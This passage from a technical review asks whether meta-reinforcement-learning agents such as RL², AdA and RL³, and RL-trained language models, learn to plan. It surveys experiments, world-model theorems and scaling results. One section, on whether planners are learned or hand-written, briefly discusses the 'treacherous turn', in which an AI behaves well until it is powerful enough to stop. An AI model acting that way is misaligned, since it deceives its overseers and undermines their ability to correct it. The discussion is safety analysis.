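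People could solve one of these tasks that AdA couldn't, which required using one object as a tool to move another. According to the AdA paper, such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so this failure may have more to do with the training tasks than with the size of the network.

The researchers varied several ingredients in separate experiments:

| Ingredient | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
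| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool was better, especially for the larger network |
| Task selection | Random, or selected for the agent's current level | Selecting tasks was much better |
| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters | Larger networks did better, especially with more attempts |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 time steps | Longer memory was better, especially on the harder tasks |
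| Memory type | Recurrent, recurrent with attention, or transformer | Attention was essential, and the transformer did best |

The parameter counts cover only the transformer. The largest agent had 533 million parameters in total. For the comparisons, the researchers did one training run per setting, which they justified by the small variation they had seen between runs.

The smaller task pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The larger pool therefore had 125 times as many tasks, but only 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games. Since the numbers of worlds and games increased together, we don't know whether AdA benefited more from new layouts or from new rules. The variety of games probably matters more for planning with newly learned rules.

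One of the two selection methods compared the agent's scores on a task with those of a policy that did nothing, and kept the task only if the comparison suggested the agent could learn from it. The other kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. Both selected more complex tasks as the agent improved, although neither was programmed to do so.

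Some changes helped only in combination. A longer effective memory helped AdA only when it also trained on more attempts per task, because training on fewer attempts did not reward using the extra memory. When trained on up to 24 attempts per task instead of up to 6, AdA continued to improve for more than 30 minutes of play. Larger networks also helped less when the training worlds were too simple.

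A transformer with 265 million parameters trained from scratch did much worse than one with 23 million. It overtook the smaller network only when it also learned to imitate a trained 23-million-parameter agent for the first four billion frames of training. Imitating a teacher helped even when the teacher was the same size as the student and the comparison counted the teacher's training. The researchers suspect that agents form poor internal representations early in training and have trouble getting rid of them later.

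AdA is therefore a poor test of whether scale alone would make an RL² agent plan. It also depended on attention over its memory, the selection of suitable tasks and a teacher. It learned to predict rewards, the value of its situation and its own action probabilities up to four steps ahead. Its training algorithm used these predictions to improve the policy, not to search through possible actions before each move.

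The paper's main experiments measure fast adaptation and don't test for planning. In one task, AdA tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently in later attempts. The researchers call this hypothesis-driven exploration. However, the goal stayed the same and every attempt began in almost the same state, so an agent could improve by remembering a successful sequence and leaving out the wasted steps.

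A better test would change the goal after AdA had discovered the rules. Suppose it had learned in one attempt that combining A and B produces C, and in another that combining C and D produces E. If it then had to make E for the first time, with only A, B and D available, it couldn't just repeat an earlier solution. An agent that could plan with the new rules would combine A and B first. In XLand, researchers could also give AdA all the rules in advance and test whether it combines them correctly on its first attempt.

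### Large collections of environments

Since AdA, other researchers have assembled large collections of environments for in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network with fixed weights improves at a task by using its record of past actions and rewards. RL² is one way to train such a network, but many recent projects use imitation instead.

*OmniRL* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on hundreds of thousands of Markov decision processes with randomly generated transitions and rewards. According to its project page, agents that train on too few tasks, or on sequences that are too short, tend to recognise familiar environments instead of learning new ones. This matches the middle stage that Kirsch and colleagues found in image classification.

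Learning a new task can also take longer than recognising a familiar one. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (2025), from the same group, reports that better generalisation may require more varied tasks and a longer period of adaptation. A simple calculation shows why adaptation might take longer. An agent that knows it faces one of 1,000 familiar tasks could in principle identify it with ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In a new environment with 32 states and four actions, it would have to try all 128 combinations of state and action to see where each one leads.

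*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) samples decision processes with 2 to 32 states and 2 to 4 actions. The states may be connected in a chain, a grid, a mesh or a random network, and the result of an action can range from almost certain to highly unpredictable. A neural network can't store the transition rules of such a varied collection in its weights, but it could still learn a model-free inner procedure that gradually adjusts the values of actions, like the transformer that learned SARSA. Planning has a clear advantage only when randomly drawn transition rules are combined with moving goals.

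Other projects collect existing environments, including robot control, driving and energy management. For *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a 928-million-parameter model on 209 tasks and tested it on 46 others. The model learned to predict a skilled demonstrator's actions from a record of experience in a task. On new tasks in four of the ten domains, it reached between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's performance after seeing 2,500 steps of a demonstration.

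This is impressive generalisation, but the training setup gives the model little opportunity to learn to plan with new rules. Each entry in the record contains an observation, an action and a reward, but not the observation that followed. The training program also shuffles the entries, so the model gets almost no direct information about where actions lead. Polubarov and colleagues left out the next observation because including it made no difference to performance. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues thought that keeping successive observations together had allowed agents to plan in StreetLearn.

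The objective also differs from that of RL². Learning to predict a demonstrator's actions leads to the averaging formula of Ortega and colleagues, which assigns no value to gathering information. So even if a much larger version of this model performed better, we would learn little about whether scaling up RL² produces planning.

Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, used an even broader collection of environments to train LDM-v0, a model from the company NeoInstinct. The model learned to imitate policies trained separately on about 3,000 environments. A single model with 308 million parameters matched those policies on about 1,000 environments and reached more than 80% of their performance on over 1,600.

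Performance improved substantially from 32 million to 308 million parameters but levelled off from there to 736 million. The largest model trained with smaller batches because of memory limits, so the comparison doesn't show that increasing size stops helping. Kulak mainly tested the models on environments from their training set, so it's unclear whether they learned strategies that transfer to new ones.

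A collection of environments can also be very broad without encouraging inner learning. If every environment looks different, the network can often recognise each one from the first observation and use a policy stored for it. Environments that look the same but follow different rules would do more to encourage learning during the task. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of how much a collection encourages learning or planning.

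The effect of size is even harder to judge in language models because they have already learned a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and tests it on others, including a maze, but any planning ability the model has may come partly from that text.

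### Separating tasks, size and depth

Planning in Sokoban doesn't require a large network. The smallest DRC(3,3) in which researchers have found a planning procedure has about 1.3 million parameters. AdA's largest version has about 400 times as many, and the Vintix II model about 700 times as many, but their published results don't establish that either plans.

However, an agent playing Sokoban avoids much of AdA's work. AdA has to interpret a first-person view, remember objects it can no longer see and discover hidden rules. It may need most of its parameters for these tasks, even if the planning procedure itself could be small. The Episodic Planning Network also planned on new maps with vectors of only 64 numbers, but its designers had specified what it should store in memory.

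A study could separate these influences with small networks and a version of Sokoban in which the length of a push varies between levels, so that the agent has to find it out by pushing. The study would vary five things:

| Variable | Possible settings | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 | Training steps and mix of difficulty |
| What changes between tasks | Layout only, or layout and rules, with fixed or moving goals | Number of tasks |
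| Depth | One, three or nine ticks per action | Parameters and memory |
| Number of parameters | The same weights for all nine ticks, or different weights for each | Depth and memory |
| Memory | 32, 96 or 288 numbers per square | Depth and, as far as possible, parameters |

Using different weights for each tick adds parameters without adding depth or memory. A network with one module and nine ticks would gain about 1.2 million parameters but would still perform nine updates on the same memory. DRC(9,1) doesn't isolate size because each of its nine modules has its own memory.

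The study would need to test combinations of these settings, since more tasks helped AdA's larger network more than its smaller one. It would also need to measure more than the number of levels solved. The researchers could give agents extra time and edit their plans, as others did in tests on the DRC. After an agent had discovered a new rule, they could give it a goal that required a sequence of moves it had never made.

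If a network with one module and nine ticks generalised from 10,000 levels as well as DRC(3,3) did, depth would be enough to explain the advantage that Guez and colleagues found. If it did no better than DRC(1,1), memory or the additional parameters would have to be part of the explanation. For planning with new rules, the most informative experiment would be to train two identical networks on the same number of levels, one with fixed rules and the other with changing rules. If only the second learned to plan with a rule it had just discovered, the difference would have to come from the tasks.

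## Built-in world models and planning procedures

Most of the networks described so far could learn a planning procedure only through training. Programmers could instead write the procedure themselves, as they have done for chess programs for decades, and leave the rest to training. Some researchers doubt that any other approach will produce strong planning.

### Who should write the planner

In a comment on Lee Sharkey's Conjecture post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a model-based reinforcement learning system whose code includes a planning procedure written by people. He granted that some planning would emerge in agents without one, but he doubted that it would ever be enough for a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. He called this a hunch he couldn't prove, and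 he acknowledged evolution as a counterexample, since it produced humans who can plan even though nobody wrote a planner for it to use.

The disagreement affects where to expect danger. If Byrnes is right, a company with no planning in its code has little to fear from a planner hidden in the weights. Sharkey worried that such a company might wrongly think itself safe. He tentatively guessed that a learned planning procedure could be much better than a hand-coded one, and cited the Bitter Lesson, Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The Bitter Lesson supports this guess less than it might seem to. Sutton named search, along with learning, as a method that keeps improving with computation, so his argument counts more against hand-coded knowledge of chess than against hand-coded search.

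Sharkey also suggested a middle case, in which designers strongly bias an agent toward learning to plan without forcing it to, and the agent does learn to plan. The Episodic Planning Network fits this case quite well, since its design made something like value iteration easy to learn without programming it in.

Byrnes replied that learned planning would be a lot worse, and linked to a longer argument for this.

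### The argument from engineering

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) disputes the idea that an automated search will do most of the designing of a general intelligence, as evolution did with the brain. He prefers to compare the genome to human-written code and a lifetime of learning to a training run.

In his view, automated design suits algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second and contains many details about the shapes and colours of objects. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but rest on a few simple principles. The same seems true of planning algorithms, since value iteration fits on one line.

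Time is another obstacle. Byrnes expected an early AGI algorithm to need weeks or months to build a common-sense understanding of the world from nothing. If each run takes a week and runs happen one at a time, the outer search produces only 52 results a year. Programmers would surely inspect each result and improve the algorithm themselves instead. RL² has avoided this problem by using short tasks, but its inner procedure has therefore had to learn far less than a person does.

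Training could instead give the inner algorithm a large initial stock of knowledge. Byrnes objected that the more a network already knows, the less reward it gains from learning during a task, and that developers would have to solve the same problem twice, since the system would need one way to build up knowledge in its weights and another to do so in its memory. He thought they would more likely keep the outer algorithm running while the system was in use. He considered this the weakest point in that part of his argument.

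Meta-learning experiments partly address the incentive problem. With enough varied tasks, as in the digit experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, a network gains more from learning during each task than from what it already knows. Byrnes also wrote that the meta-learning work he knew of only adjusted some settings in human-designed learning algorithms. That does not describe RL² well, because nobody writes its inner learning rule.

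The section that best matches Byrnes's reply to Sharkey is about speed. Two networks with the same architecture make a computer carry out almost the same low-level operations, whatever they have learned. A network that learns a procedure involving sorting a list therefore has to imitate sorting with matrix multiplications, although the chip could sort far faster by running ordinary code. Byrnes expected such mismatches to slow down learned algorithms by orders of magnitude, except for computations that happen to suit the network. For example, the update rule of a Hopfield network, a kind of artificial memory, is equivalent to the attention operation in a transformer.

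Planning in Sokoban appears to benefit from this exception, because a convolutional network is well suited to spreading a route from square to square. DRC(9,1) solved most of the hard levels in a fraction of the time that the tree search of Guez and colleagues took. The search solved more levels, so the times aren't directly comparable, but they show no sign that learned planning is far slower. Unlike a hand-written search, however, a DRC couldn't solve larger zigzag corridors by taking longer.

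### How much help to give

Designers don't have to choose between writing the whole planner and writing none of it. They can supply different amounts of help:

| Programmers supply | Training still has to find |
|---|---|
| A prediction task alongside the reward | A model, a way to plan with it, and when to do so |
| Estimates of how good each action is | How to explore, and how far to trust the estimates |
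| A model that the agent can query | What to ask, and how to use the answers |
| A complete search procedure | The model, and the judgements that guide the search |

A prediction task is the smallest of these additions, and both AdA and the agent of Lampinen and colleagues trained with one. It can give a network better information to plan with, but it doesn't train the network to compare possible futures. It also isn't always necessary, since the DRC learned from reward alone where a pushed box would land.

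### Adding a conventional learner to RL²

Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, gave an RL² agent a second, conventional reinforcement learning procedure that starts afresh with every task. At each step it does the following:

1. It counts what has happened after each action in each state, and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities $\hat P$ and average rewards $\hat r$ of the current task.
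2. It runs value iteration on this estimated model:

$$Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

3. It gives the RL² agent the value of the best action in the current state, how far each other action falls short of it, and how often the agent has tried each one.

The agent is a transformer that receives these numbers along with its usual history and chooses an action. It needs the counts to judge how reliable the values are. An action that failed on its only try may look bad by chance, while one with the same average after 50 tries is probably bad.

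In RL³, people supply a procedure for planning with newly learned rules. Suppose an agent reaches the goal of a maze by a long route, and on a later attempt reaches a point on that route by a shorter path. Value iteration joins the shorter path to the rest of the old route, although the agent has never walked the combined route. But value iteration treats the estimated model as correct, so its values don't include what the agent might gain by exploring. The agent still has to learn from reward when exploring is worthwhile.

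Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with an improved RL² agent that also used a transformer. On bandits with five arms, where there are no routes to plan, the added values made almost no difference, with RL² collecting 392.1 over 500 pulls and RL³ 393.2. On Duan and colleagues' random decision problems with ten states, the agents did about equally well for up to 500 steps. With longer trials, RL³ kept improving and RL² got worse.

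RL³'s clearest gains over RL² came in grid worlds with obstacles, slippery tiles and fatal tiles. It scored considerably higher on grids with 11 squares to a side, and its lead was greater on grids with 13. It matched RL²'s performance with only 50% as many training iterations on the smaller grids and 30% as many on the larger ones. When movement on most tiles was predictable, both agents improved, but RL³'s gain was 80% larger, probably because value estimates become accurate sooner when actions have reliable results.

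On the larger grids, the extra procedure roughly doubled the computing time for each trial. A version that treated pairs of neighbouring squares as one place increased the time by 10% and kept more than 90% of the performance.

If the RL² transformer had already learned to calculate good values from its history, supplying them should have changed little. The results therefore suggest that training by reward had not taught it to plan equally well in these mazes. But the values may also have helped by compressing hundreds of past steps into a few numbers, so that the transformer did not have to remember those steps. Testing an agent that receives the estimated transition probabilities without value iteration would help separate the two effects.

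The reported results are also medians of three training runs, in small worlds where the agent could always observe its exact location. In a first-person world like AdA's, the added procedure would need a way to recognise places before it could count what happens in them.

### A model to consult

Another option is to supply a world model and let the agent learn how to use it. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) did this in *Thinker*. Before each real action, the agent takes a fixed number of imaginary ones in a learned model of the environment, for 20 steps in all in the usual setup. It can try one sequence of actions, return to the current state and try another. It learns through ordinary reinforcement learning which sequences to try and how to use the results to choose a real action. The agent learned to plan in Sokoban this way without a hand-written search algorithm.

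In Thinker, the amount of imagined play before a move doesn't depend on the situation. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an RL² agent that decides when to think. The agent had to find a hidden reward in a small maze and then return to it from other places. The maze's walls changed from task to task. At any point the agent could imagine a sequence of moves instead of making a real one. Imagining a sequence took 120 milliseconds of the agent's limited time, and a real move took 400.

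The agent learned to think more when it was far from the reward, as people do in the same task. It became more likely to take the first step of an imagined route if that route reached the reward, and less likely if it didn't. The result of the imagined route changed only the activity in the network's memory, since the weights were already fixed. This design comes about as close as any of these to making planning a learned part of RL². However, the researchers built in the ability to imagine a sequence, and the agent could see the walls, so it didn't have to discover the layout before planning.

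### A fixed search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model but is given a complete, hand-written tree search. The model predicts rewards, the value of a situation and promising actions, and the search uses these predictions to examine possible futures. During training, the search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The model then learns to predict the actions the search favored, which makes the next search better.

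MuZero matched the strength of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, even though its search did not use the exact rules, as AlphaZero's had. Its median score on 57 Atari games was about 2,041% of a human player's. The best earlier system, R2D2, which doesn't search, scored about 1,921%.

Longer searches after training made MuZero much stronger at Go but helped little in Atari. It still played Atari well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following its learned policy without looking ahead. The network had apparently already learned most of what the search could add. This is the same kind of amortisation that Ortega and colleagues described, but here the network learned from a hand-written planner.

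Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied how planning contributes to a system based on MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In this system, search can provide better choices for the network to imitate, select the actions that produce training data, and select actions after training. They switched these uses on and off across tasks that included Sokoban, a small version of Go and simulated robots. Search helped mainly during training, through the first two uses. Shallow searches usually worked as well as deep ones, except in the tasks that demanded the most reasoning. Planning alone was not enough to make an agent generalise well to new situations.

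These results qualify Byrnes's view. A hand-written planner can be very valuable in training and still be nearly dispensable afterwards, at least where the rules stay the same. The results don't establish this for an agent that has just learned new rules, because training can't have stored good responses to rules that didn't exist yet. Such an agent needs look-ahead most, and would lose it by relying on its policy alone.

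### Can a competent agent do without a model?

RL² agents receive no world model from their designers, but this may not limit how far ahead they can plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals must have learned a world model.

A simple goal in their framework is to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and an agent can achieve a larger goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine by a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success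 is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

The proof treats the agent as a black box and works out the rules of the environment from its choices. Here is a simplified example. A robot can push a stiff door as often as it likes, and each push gets it into the next room with probability 0.7. Researchers who don't know this probability offer the robot two ways to succeed. If its first action is to turn left, it must then push the door ten times and get through at most $k$ times. If it turns right first, it must get through more than $k$ times. They repeat the offer with different values of $k$:

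| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at $k=7$, so the researchers can estimate the probability at about 7 in 10, though anything between roughly 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. With 100 pushes, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to 0.694–0.704. An imperfect robot also works. If it only has to achieve half the best possible chance of success, it may choose wrongly at $k=6$ or $7$, but not at $5$ or $8$.

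By asking similar questions about every action in every state, one can reconstruct the whole set of transition probabilities. If $P$ is a true probability and $\hat P$ is its estimate, the theorem limits the error to

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 51 gives an error of at most about 0.11. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have to handle goals of depth 451 to guarantee the same accuracy. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a good deal about its environment if it does relatively well on very long tasks.

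The first agent may know little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, its error could be as high as 0.007, seven times the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited foresight only need to learn the more common transitions.

The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent fully observes the state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It does not require a particular agent design or training method.

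Real agents may be good at most goals of a given depth but very bad at a few, and then the guarantee no longer holds. An experiment tested this case with agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents always failed at some achievable goals, but the average error in the reconstructed model was still low, and it shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

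### Having a model without planning

The word "model" has a weak meaning in this theorem, namely any approximation of the transition probabilities that one could work out from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the robot in the example stored only a list of first actions, with "right" next to every number up to 6 and "left" next to the others. The researchers could recover the probability of 0.7 from that list, although the robot never predicts what a push will do or compares two futures.

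Richens and colleagues state that their proof doesn't show whether an agent uses the model to plan. An agent could also have an accurate model but plan badly with it. In that case, studying its choices may not reveal what it knows, but probing its internal activity might.

They nonetheless argue that the theorem removes one of the main reasons for building model-free agents, which is to avoid having to learn a model. If a general agent has to learn one anyway, they suggest, designers might as well build it in and use it for planning. The theorem supports Byrnes's view that capable agents will have models, but not his view that people must write them. It would apply to an RL² agent that became good enough at long, varied tasks just as it would to MuZero.

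Agents that pursue only next-step goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at reaching its goals without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. It only has to pick the action most likely to work, and the same action can be best under many different sets of probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. Both extensions matter for RL², whose agents usually sample their actions from probabilities and face tasks with hidden properties.

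For agents that choose at random, Cifuentes's theorem requires a failure rate below one half. The door example shows why. A robot could flip a coin to choose between left and right, then do its best with that option. The chances of the two options always add up to 1, so it would succeed half the time for every $k$. That is at least half of the best possible chance, yet researchers could learn nothing about the door from its first actions. Below that failure rate, the robot must favour the better option whenever the difference is large enough, so researchers can estimate the probability from where its preference changes. The estimate is less accurate than for an agent that doesn't randomise, but still improves with depth.

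Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to master. Ten pushes can produce 1,024 different sequences of successes and failures, and the two options in the example cover all of them. His stronger result needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the original theorem.

An RL² agent that faces new rules in every task can't reliably achieve long goals from the first step, because it doesn't yet know what its actions do. But after it has explored, one could treat its weights and current memory contents together as a fixed policy. If that policy reliably achieved long and varied goals in the new environment, the original theorem would imply that it contained a model of the new rules. The weights were fixed before the task began, so anything specific to those rules would have to be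 in the memory.

This guarantee does not cover StreetLearn, where each goal is a single place that the agent must eventually reach. Such a goal has a depth of one, which makes the theorem's limit on the error too loose to be informative. The evidence that the Episodic Planning Network models a new neighbourhood therefore still consists of its short routes and the distances decoded from its activity.

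## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far started reinforcement learning with random weights. Today's most capable agents start as language models, which have learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from an enormous amount of text. Many of those texts contain plans, searches and corrected mistakes. These agents can also write out their reasoning before they act, which lets them do extra computation that the 2016 RL² agents could not.

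### The context window as memory

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Whatever it learns during a task has to go into its context window, the text it can take into account when it chooses the next token. Most parts of RL² therefore have a counterpart:

| RL² agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Memory state | Contents of the context window |
| Task drawn from the distribution | One problem, game or errand |
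| Previous actions and rewards as inputs | Written record of earlier moves and their results |
| Ticks before an action, in some designs | Tokens written before an action |

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* formalizes the correspondence. The agent chooses each action based on the history of all its episodes in the same environment, as in an RL² trial. Any procedure that turns such histories into action probabilities then counts as a reinforcement learning algorithm, even if it performs poorly.

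The most common way of training language models to reason fits RL² less closely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the model's final answer, and training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r\,]\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is a problem drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is everything the model writes in response, and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model gets one attempt and usually no outside information while it writes. A maths problem is similar in this respect to a Sokoban level, where the player can see everything they need from the start. This training rewards the model for working out an answer but gives it no reason to explore an unfamiliar environment.

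A language model can do a longer computation by writing tokens before it answers. A transformer with 60 layers performs 60 sequential steps to produce one token. If it writes 500 tokens before answering, the chain can be about 30,000 layers long, because each new token is an input to the next pass. But each layer can use the internal activity of earlier tokens only from the layers below it, so a result from the top layer gets back to the bottom only through the output token. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, whereas a looped network passes on its whole internal state.

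A model can therefore plan in its text, in its internal activity, or in both. Written plans are easier to study because anyone can read and edit them, but a model doesn't necessarily follow them. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) points out that a model may write down all the variables it needs for a decision and still fail to use them as the planning problem gets more complex. By Bush and colleagues' definition, a written plan counts as planning only if the model evaluates the plan's consequences and the plan influences the model's actions.

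### Training across several attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, from the 2026 ICLR conference, brings language-model training closer to RL². Its method, LaMer, trains Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, in these steps:

1. The model attempts a task, choosing one action after another from a text description of the situation.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
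3. The environment returns to the same starting state, and the model tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the context window. It gets up to three attempts.
4. Outer learning changes the weights to raise the reward over the whole series. Each reflection earns credit from the reward of the attempt that follows it.

The objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G_1+\beta\,G_2+\beta^2 G_3\,\big],$$

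where $G_n$ is the discounted reward from attempt $n$ (0 if the agent has already succeeded) and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. This separate discount for later attempts is the main difference from the original RL² objective. A small calculation shows what this number controls. Suppose one agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts, whatever happened before. Another spends its first attempt gathering information and then succeeds 90% of the time. If success is worth 1 and only the discount between attempts matters, the first agent scores 0.60 and the second 0.57 when $\beta$ is 0.6. At 0.9 they score 0.73 and 0.88, so exploring first becomes the better policy.

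In the experiments, a value of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and in Webshop, a simulated shopping site. A value of 0.9 helped in MineSweeper, where the player has to infer the positions of hidden mines.

The researchers compared LaMer with three ways of prompting the untrained model and with four ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. LaMer and the ordinary algorithms all used 24 attempts per task for every update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. GiGPO was the strongest of the ordinary algorithms.

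| Task | Attempts | Untrained model | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1 | 6.8 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| | 3 | 12.9 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 1 | 4.5 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| | 3 | 8.6 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 1 | 1.4 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| | 3 | 2.3 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

Nearly all of LaMer's advantage comes after the first attempt. The GiGPO agent hardly benefits from trying again, so it must keep failing on the same levels. If each attempt had an independent 41.6% chance of solving each Sokoban level, three attempts would solve 80% of them. Ordinary training made the agent's attempts more alike, while LaMer kept more of the untrained model's variety.

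This is good evidence of inner learning but weaker evidence of planning, especially in Sokoban. The game has no hidden information, so a perfect planner could work out beforehand anything a failed attempt reveals. LaMer's agent instead discovers that a push is fatal by making it, so its improvement from 42.4% to 55.9% comes partly from trial and error rather than from looking ahead.

The researchers also varied what the agent could remember between attempts. These are the success rates within three attempts:

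| Kept in the context window | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Without the reflections, LaMer did worse than GiGPO in Sokoban. So rewarding later attempts was not enough in that game, and the agent also needed a useful summary of its experience. Pretraining gave the model the ability to write one, but the gain came from combining the written reflections with reinforcement learning. Writing alone didn't help. Reflexion, which prompts the model to reflect between attempts without any reinforcement learning, solved only 12.1% of the Sokoban levels in three attempts.

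LaMer still beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about ten percentage points on the Sokoban levels with the most boxes, and by about five on the MineSweeper boards with the most mines. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of task and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the cooling tasks and 50.2% of the tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Cooling an object in a fridge takes much the same steps as heating it in a microwave, which the agents had practised. The experiment doesn't test whether the agents can plan with unfamiliar rules.

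*MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games with several players. Its agent plays the same opponent over a series of episodes and writes reflections between them. Training uses the reward from the final episode, so the agent is free to explore in the earlier ones, much as in First-Explore.

### Habits the model already has

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If one in 1,000 of a model's attempts includes a change of course after a mistake, and training samples four attempts per problem, this behaviour will appear on about one problem in 250. To be strengthened, it also has to appear in an attempt that succeeds.

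In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about three billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and received identical training, but Qwen's score rose to about 60% and Llama's to about 30%.

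The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting a subgoal, and reasoning backward from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen used all four more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters used them more than the smaller Llama but still rarely abandoned a failing approach, so greater size alone didn't make all four habits common.

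To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of examples and then applied reinforcement learning as before:

| Examples shown to Llama first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Reasoning that backtracks, alone or with other habits | Substantial improvement, up to Qwen's level or above |
| The four habits, but always with a wrong answer | Same as with correct examples |
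| Empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length | About 30–35% |

The condition with wrong answers is the most informative, because Llama saw no good solutions in it and so can't have improved by copying them. It learned a way of working, then learned from reward to use it well. After Llama had seen all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking, while subgoals and backward reasoning became less common.

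The filler control rules out length as the explanation, but not serial computation, because a fixed filler token can't carry a result from the model's upper layers back to its lower ones. Useful reasoning both searches for an answer and carries back the intermediate results that a longer computation needs.

Models can also learn these habits in pretraining. The researchers made two sets of mathematical texts with 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and one with hardly any, and continued pretraining a copy of Llama on each. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the first set did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

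Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits are necessary for this kind of improvement. Their evidence supports this for two small models, one game and 250 training steps. The habits can't be necessary for planning in general, because the Sokoban networks learned a form of backtracking from random weights. But those networks trained far longer and earned points for single boxes, while a model playing Countdown with no useful habits has much less to learn from.

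### New abilities or better selection

If pretraining supplies the habits, reinforcement learning might do no more than make a model use them reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing trained models with the models they came from. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the expected value is

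$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Consider two problems and a base model that solves the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.01. Training raises the first probability to 0.95 and lowers the second to 0:

| Model | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 47.5% | 50% |

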